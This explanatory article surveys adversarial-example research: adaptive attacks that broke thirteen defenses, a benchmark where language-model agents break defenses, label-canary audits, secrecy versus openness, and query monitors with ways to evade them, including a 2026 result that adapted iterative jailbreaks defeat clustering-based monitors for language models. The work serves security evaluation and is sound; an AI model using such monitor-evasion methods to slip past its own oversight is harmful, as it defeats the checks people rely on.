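The gradient describes only what happens while the same values stay largest, so the attacker can learn almost nothing about the jumps from it. The designers masked the gradient on purpose. With adversarial training added, the network appeared to be 50.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 under attack.

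Tramèr and colleagues reasoned that averaging over the jumps might reveal a clear slope in the score. At each of 100 PGD steps, they tried 20,000 small changes to the image and estimated a smoothed gradient from how the output responded. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone.

The attack ran the network about two million times per image, which takes a lot of computation but is feasible for a tester. It estimated its gradients from the network's outputs alone, so an attacker with a sealed copy of the network that returned scores could run it without seeing the weights.

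The other twelve defenses failed for various reasons and to varying degrees. The table compares five of the thirteen, all tested on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | What the new attack did differently | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | averaged over many small changes | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble trained to have diverse members | took larger and more numerous steps, then added another attack | 48% | 0% |
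| Ensemble based on error-correcting codes | removed steps that made gradients unreliable and tried several target classes | 57% | 5% |
| Classifier with a separate detector for each class | fooled only the detector for the chosen class | 30% | 11% |
| Mixup inference with adversarial training | averaged over the defense's random choices | 57% | 43.9% |

An attacker who knows a defense completely can still fail through lack of effort. Breaking the diverse ensemble required no special knowledge, but its designers had run several standard attacks for only ten steps, each too small to get far. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. A newer attack, which did not exist when the designers ran their tests, succeeded on the remaining images.

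Mixup inference, which blends each input with other images and averages the answers, still had an accuracy of 43.9%, slightly above the baseline model's 42.5%. The term "circumvented" covers both this result and a fall to zero accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues explicitly avoid saying that the ideas behind the defenses are worthless.

Most of the thirteen teams whose defenses Tramèr and colleagues broke had tried to follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which suggests that it is hard to apply. Many had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense, without adjusting it to their own. Others combined so many terms in one objective that the attack became hard to optimize. The attacks that succeeded were consistently simpler than the teams' own and used only known techniques. Twelve of the teams replied to Tramèr and colleagues and confirmed the results.

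Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. For example, rounding the toy filter's features stops FGSM but leaves the filter as easy to evade as before. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat attacks on earlier defenses only as a basic check. By *AutoAdvExBench*'s count, later studies had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective by 2025. That year, researchers also attacked twelve defenses for language models, and none withstood strong adaptive attacks.

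### Automating adaptive attacks

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They compared their attacks with AutoAttack on four defenses that both had been tested on. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defenses that their own attacks broke completely. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to many defenses, such as detectors.

AutoAttack follows fixed procedures, whereas an AI agent based on a language model can read about a defense and write a new attack. Carlini and Tramèr later helped build a benchmark that tests this ability. The agent receives a defense's code and a description, such as the paper that introduced it, and must produce adversarial examples that defeat the defense.

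The benchmark's builders started from 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 distinct defenses with public code. Most of the code still didn't run after a few hours of work, often because it depended on outdated software. The first version of the benchmark used 51 working implementations from 46 papers. It also included 24 simplified versions of published defenses from a self-study course, written in clean, readable code.

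Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, reported the following results in the conference version:

| Attacker | Exercise-style defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two models did almost equally well on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defenses. Much of the difficulty of breaking real defenses evidently came from working with messy research code, so the defenses that survived may have done so as much because their code was messy as because they were robust. Like a failed PGD attack, an agent's failure to break a defense is only weak evidence that the defense works.

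The models' training data may have included published attacks on some of the defenses, which could inflate the scores. But in the first version, giving the models the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve their success.

The scores date from 2025, and agents have become far more capable since then, so the 37% is best read as a minimum for what they can do. Even that figure contradicts a strict reading of the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Automation also matters for Kerckhoffs's principle, because until recently an attacker who learned a defense's design still needed considerable expertise to exploit it. As agents supply more of that expertise, a leaked design becomes more useful to ordinary attackers.

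### Auditing with mislabeled training images

Tests with even a good adaptive attack usually give an average success rate, such as 37% over the test images. But an attacker who knows the model can try many inputs privately and send only one that works. If each of ten scam messages independently has a 37% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.63¹⁰, or about 99%.

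Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, propose looking for a model's weakest points on purpose. They borrow the idea of a canary from audits of privacy in machine learning. Here a canary is a training image that the auditor deliberately gives the wrong label. The audit has five steps:

1. Train a reference model on the original data.
2. For each training image, take the wrong class with the highest logit as its possible new label.
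3. Choose the images that seem easiest to push across the boundary, and replace their correct labels with the wrong ones.
4. Train the defended model on the altered data, and keep only the canaries that it has learned to label wrongly.
5. Attack each remaining canary within the usual budget, trying to restore its original, correct label.

The third step ranks the images by the score

m(x) − ε‖∇ₓm(x)‖₁

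where m is the correct class's logit minus that of the chosen wrong class. This estimates the lowest margin an ℓ∞ attacker can reach, in the same way as a gradient penalty does.

Jung and Szyller tested the audit on CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255, replacing the labels of 1% of the training images. MART and TRADES are variants of PGD training, the method of Mądry and colleagues. MART puts more emphasis on images the network misclassifies, and TRADES explicitly balances accuracy against robustness.

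| Training method | Robust accuracy | Success of ordinary attack | Canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 64.3% |

The three networks score almost the same on the usual measures but differ clearly on the canaries. With PGD training, the attack had already restored 61% of the learned canaries at half the budget.

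The gap between 37% and 91% probably overstates how much ordinary tests miss, because the auditor chose canaries that were easy to move, and these should be more vulnerable than average. In a further test with TRADES, Jung and Szyller instead picked both the images and their wrong labels at random. The attack restored 52.3% of the learned canaries, compared with an ordinary success rate of 38.8%, so the gap shrank from about 26 points to 13.5.

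Part of the remaining gap may come from the wrong labels. To restore a canary, the attack moves the network's prediction back toward the correct answer, which thousands of correctly labeled images support, while a real attacker has to move it away from that answer, which may well be harder. The audit therefore measures how shallowly a network has learned an exception, which is only indirectly connected to real evasion.

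Jung and Szyller keep the attack fixed and present the audit as a complement to existing tests. If a defense makes gradients useless, the same PGD attack may fail on canaries too, so the audit cannot replace an adaptive attack. The audit also requires control over training, so an outside tester who has only the finished model can't insert canaries.

They also audited two certified defenses. With randomized smoothing, the average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. The attack restored 27% of the learned canaries within its full budget, but none inside their certified radii, so they found no violation of the proofs.

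## Whether keeping a defense secret helps

Critics of worst-case testing reply that hardly any real attacker knows as much as testers assume under Kerckhoffs's principle. In *Revisiting the adversarial machine learning threat landscape*, the IBM researcher Kevin Eykholt asked whether protecting against white-box attacks is futile and proposed judging defenses by black-box attacks instead. He pointed out that many defenses built against white-box attacks fail against black-box ones, because these defenses only make adversarial examples harder to find.

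*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) gives the standard reply. The designers of a defense called Sabre had objected that gradient-free attacks were outside its scope. The paper argues that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it and use only the loss, so a defense that fails against a black-box attack has also failed the white-box test. This answers Eykholt's point about broken defenses, but not the complaint that the tests assume unrealistic attackers.

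### Systems that restrict access

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, develop that complaint. A classifier is usually one part of a larger system with logins, logs and staff who respond to alarms. Tests that give the attacker only the model leave these out, so designers get credit only for changing the model or filtering its inputs. All 31 evasion defenses in a widely used IBM software library are of these two kinds.

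Eykholt and colleagues' main example is an attack that Xiaojun Xu and colleagues published in 2023 on a hospital system that flags suspicious access to patient records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, opens extra records to make one improper access look normal. The attack assumes that the attacker has the detector's weights. It works best with the hospital's complete access log, which averages 82,498 entries per week, but Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows 30% of it. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 entries in a week, or 0.2%. An attacker with enough inside access to get the rest could probably bypass the detector altogether.

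They also reviewed four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In one, the email security company Proofpoint included its spam model's scores in the headers of messages it scanned. Researchers sent many emails through the system, trained a surrogate model on the scores, and used the surrogate to design emails that evaded the filter. In another, a misconfigured server exposed the face-recognition company Clearview AI's source code and passwords, which would have let an intruder download its models.

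These cases support both sides. Proofpoint could have made the attack harder by removing the scores from the headers, as Eykholt and colleagues would recommend. But under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should expect leaks like Clearview's. Eykholt and colleagues regard such a leak as an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies. Those remedies are a reasonable way to prevent leaks, but they don't protect a classifier whose weights have already leaked.

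### What phishers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of how attackers behave in practice. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They also asked a security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector. According to Apruzzese's conference slides (2023), the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages in July 2022, and experts had to review them by hand.

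In NIST's summary of the study, 100 of the uncertain pages, about 2%, were adversarial. These pages came from simple edits such as cropping.

A larger study found similar methods. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors that compare a page's appearance with those of well-known brands. They used about 451,000 real phishing pages and examined 6,000 of the detectors' failures by hand. Some phishers had removed the logo or changed its color. One had replaced the "facebook" logo with the same word in capitals and a different font.

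This is good evidence that simple evasion is common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated evasion is rare. The company's sample contained only pages on which its detector was uncertain. A maximum-confidence attack aims to make the detector confidently wrong, so a page that succeeded would not have reached the experts. Incident databases have a similar gap, because victims can't report evasions they don't notice.

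Phishers also have little reason to compute gradients while cropping a logo is enough to evade detection. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* calls for threat models that take attackers' costs into account. On that view, sophisticated methods would become more worthwhile if a defense stopped the simple ones, so attackers' current behavior is a poor guide to how they would respond to a better detector.

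The phishing evidence weakens the case for norm budgets more than the case for assuming full knowledge. A phisher who knows nothing about the detector can remove a logo, which an attacker limited to changing each pixel by 8/255 cannot do even with knowledge of every weight. Evtimov and colleagues likewise considered unsophisticated attacks more probable and just as hard to stop. A realistic test would allow edits such as removing a logo, and could still assume the attacker knows how the detector works.

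### Limiting answers and watching for probes

To deny attackers information, owners can return fewer details, limit the number of queries or watch for signs of probing. A spammer who sees only labels needs about 30 queries to learn the ratios of the toy filter's weights, ten for each of three searches. With a limit of ten queries per account, the spammer needs three accounts instead of one.

Some systems need not reveal their outputs to outsiders. A hospital has no reason to tell staff how its record monitor scored them, and a malware author may learn that a network detector has caught a program only when the program stops reporting back. Eykholt and colleagues criticize attack papers for ignoring how slow and uncertain such indirect feedback is.

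Query monitors look for signs of an attack across a series of queries. A query-based attack usually changes its input a little at a time, so it sends many nearly identical queries. Blacklight, a monitor from 2022, computes short fingerprints of patches of each image and raises an alarm if too many of them match those of an earlier query.

Eykholt and colleagues set Blacklight to store the last 50 queries and put it in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, succeeded in all 100 trials without Blacklight, after an average of 72 queries, and in 13 with it.

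PGD succeeded in only 7 trials, but this figure means little. The simulation sent each round of PGD's changes to the monitored system, whereas an attacker who has the weights can run every step on a private computer and send only the finished image. The attacks also probably exceeded their stated budget of 8/255, because PGD succeeded every time without the monitor, while the same network kept 52% accuracy under PGD at that budget in a separate test.

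An attacker can disguise probes by mixing in harmless queries. With 35 rounds of harmless queries between attack rounds, Square Attack's successes rose from 13 to 23. Eykholt and colleagues report success rates of almost 100% with longer gaps. Without monitoring, the attack took about 15 rounds, so putting 50 harmless queries between rounds would add only about 700 queries. However, the attacker has to guess how long the monitor's memory is, and a guess that is too low leads to detection.

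Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts, which defeats a monitor that checks each account separately. Comparing queries from all users avoids this problem but could raise false alarms. Eykholt and colleagues found no false matches when they ran Blacklight on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 4,890 voice commands and 117,577 photographs of landmarks.

That result depends on harmless users sending distinct images. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) mixed the first 50 queries of various attacks into 7,000 harmless images, including 2,000 frames from fixed cameras, which often look nearly the same. The table shows average results over five attacks on an ImageNet classifier.

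| Monitor | Attack queries caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues' monitor | 100% | 6% |

One monitor collects similar queries and checks whether the classifier's scores for them are correlated over time. An attacker uses the answers to earlier queries to build each new one, so the scores tend to drift, while scores for camera frames usually do not.

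Lee and colleagues also showed how to evade Blacklight. Their attack changes one pixel in every patch enough to alter the patch's fingerprint, so nearly identical images no longer match. To prevent this, their own monitor adds a secret random number, which works like a cryptographic key, before computing fingerprints. They report that the monitor withstood OARS, an attack that probes the monitor to learn how different its queries must be to avoid an alarm. But OARS was designed for monitors that check only similarity, so an attack that also disguises the drift in scores would be a harder test.

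Monitors for language models have the same weakness. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found that linking similar queries across users cut one attack's success rate from 77% to 0%, but that adapted attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time.

A defense can also mislead attackers. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, consider attackers who study a network intrusion detector through side effects such as its response time. When their system detects signs of this probing, it slightly alters the traffic features the attacker seems to be exploiting, so that the attacker draws false conclusions about the detector. They report that this prevents evasion without making the detector less accurate. An attacker who knows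 about the method has reason to distrust the feedback and repeat each probe, so a convincing test would have to include such an attacker.

Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use ordinary-looking queries to train a surrogate model, then develop the attack offline. Even a perfect query monitor might then receive only one suspicious input, the finished adversarial example.

### Hiding whether a model is defended

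Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied whether an attacker choosing a surrogate model benefits from knowing whether the target has a defense. They ran nine transfer attacks, using 18 image classifiers as surrogates and 163 others as targets. The defended models came from RobustBench.

Attacks worked better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, attacks using undefended surrogates caused errors on 77.41% of images, 49.20 percentage points more than attacks using the best defended surrogate. Against defended models, even the least effective defended surrogate produced an error rate 4.61 points higher than the undefended surrogates did. The corresponding gaps on ImageNet were 25.05 and 1.71 points. These figures are averages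 over the nine attacks, and two weak attacks did not follow the pattern in every case.

These gaps show how much a wrong guess hurts the attacker. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to find out how much secrecy helps the defender. The table gives the error rate on ImageNet for one of the stronger attacks, VNI-FGSM. The attacker chooses the row and wants a high error rate, while the defender chooses the column and wants a low one.

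| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

In the leader-follower game, the defender announces a choice of model and the attacker responds. The attacker uses an undefended surrogate against an undefended model and gets 58.16%, or a defended surrogate against a defended model and gets 36.41%. The defender therefore chooses a defended model.

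In the simultaneous game, neither side knows the other's choice, and the defender can gain by being unpredictable. Suppose the defender uses an undefended model with probability q. The attacker's two options are equally good when

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

which gives q ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07% for either surrogate. Announcing the choice therefore costs the defender 36.41 − 36.07 = 0.34 percentage points.

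Across the nine attacks and two datasets, the loss from disclosure ranged from 0 to 1.04 points and was zero in 7 of the 18 cases. This loss is much smaller than the 49-point gap because a sensible defender will usually defend the model, and a sensible attacker will expect this. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the loss was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

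Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security. Their result is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, however, because the defender in their leader-follower game can announce only a definite choice. If the defender published the probability q and kept only each random draw secret, the attacker could do no better than 36.07%. The draw is the useful secret and works like a key. It must also be repeated, because if the defender draws once and runs the same model for months, an attacker who can send queries may soon find out which kind of model it is.

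The study covers only transfer attacks and the disclosure of a single fact, so it can't show how much an owner would gain by hiding a whole design. Its results also support testing against attackers who know a defense is in use. Earlier benchmarks of transfer attacks used only undefended surrogates and so greatly underestimated the danger. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack with an undefended surrogate raised the error rate by less than 5 points, while the best attack with a defended surrogate raised it by 17 points.

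### What openness contributes

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, including when the owner has already taken every known precaution. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because that is risky and can give the owner false confidence.

They also argue that secrecy weakens systems indirectly, because fewer outsiders look for flaws. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes an attack on it, and a malicious person can still find it when the system is hidden. In computer security, companies therefore pay outsiders who report flaws, and NIST chooses encryption standards through public competitions in which every entrant must publish its full design.

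One example is anonymized data. Companies and public bodies released records such as people's Netflix viewing histories, believing that removing names protected the people in them. Some researchers had doubts, but practice changed only after others identified individuals in the published data. Research on evasion has a similar history. Distillation and many later defenses looked secure in their designers' tests, and outsiders could break them because the designers had published their methods.

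Hall and colleagues rely on the history of computer security rather than on measurements, and they write about AI in general more than about evasion. The comparison with computer security is imperfect because a software company can often fix a reported bug with a small update, but nobody knows how to make an image classifier fully robust, so a published attack may keep working for years. They mention a proposal, made for much the same reason, to compare AI with biosecurity instead.

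The other difference is that disclosure can make a measurement less useful. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that people may game a metric once they know a system uses it, and say they know of no good parallel in computer security. A spam filter that counts the word "free" catches less spam once spammers learn this and write "fr3e". The problem is smaller for features that attackers must keep, such as the script in a malicious PDF.

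Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the flaws they find. They favor graded disclosure over having owners publish everything at once. Under graded disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the owner first, allows time for a fix and then informs the public.

### Judging a defense and publishing a system

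The two sides often address different questions. Carlini and colleagues mainly ask how to judge a defense, while Hall and colleagues ask what to reveal about a system. An owner can test a filter against spammers who know everything about it and still keep its weights secret. Fenaux and colleagues found a small benefit from hiding a model's status, but that doesn't justify testing the model only against attackers who don't know its status.

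Eykholt and colleagues challenge the way researchers judge defenses, but most of their proposals are compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle. A query limit doesn't have to be secret, because a spammer who knows that each account gets ten queries still can't make more from that account. Returning only labels and requiring proof of identity to open an account don't depend on secrecy either. These measures restrict what attackers can do, so a fair test should include them and let the attacker look for ways around them, such as opening more accounts.

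The table applies the two questions separately to a deployed filter. The last column is a judgment about typical cases, and the filter's owner may have good reasons to decide differently.

| Information | Should the test assume that attackers know it? | Should the owner publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of defense and its threat model | yes | usually, so that outsiders can check the claim |
| Query limits and form of the output | yes, but the limits still apply | little reason not to, since users can discover them |
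| Features the filter measures | yes | depends on how easily attackers can change them |
| Trained weights | yes, unless the claim explicitly excludes such attackers | depends on whether outside testing is worth more than the extra work for attackers |
| Random key for the query monitor | no | no |
| A newly discovered evasion | yes | after the owner has had time to respond |

An owner who relies partly on secrecy can show how much it helps by reporting results against attackers who know the secret and attackers who don't. Eykholt and colleagues' tests of the Blacklight monitor come close to this, since they include attackers who ignore the monitor and attackers who space out their probes to outlast its memory. The owner of such a monitor would learn from these tests that most of its protection depends on attackers not knowing how long its memory lasts.
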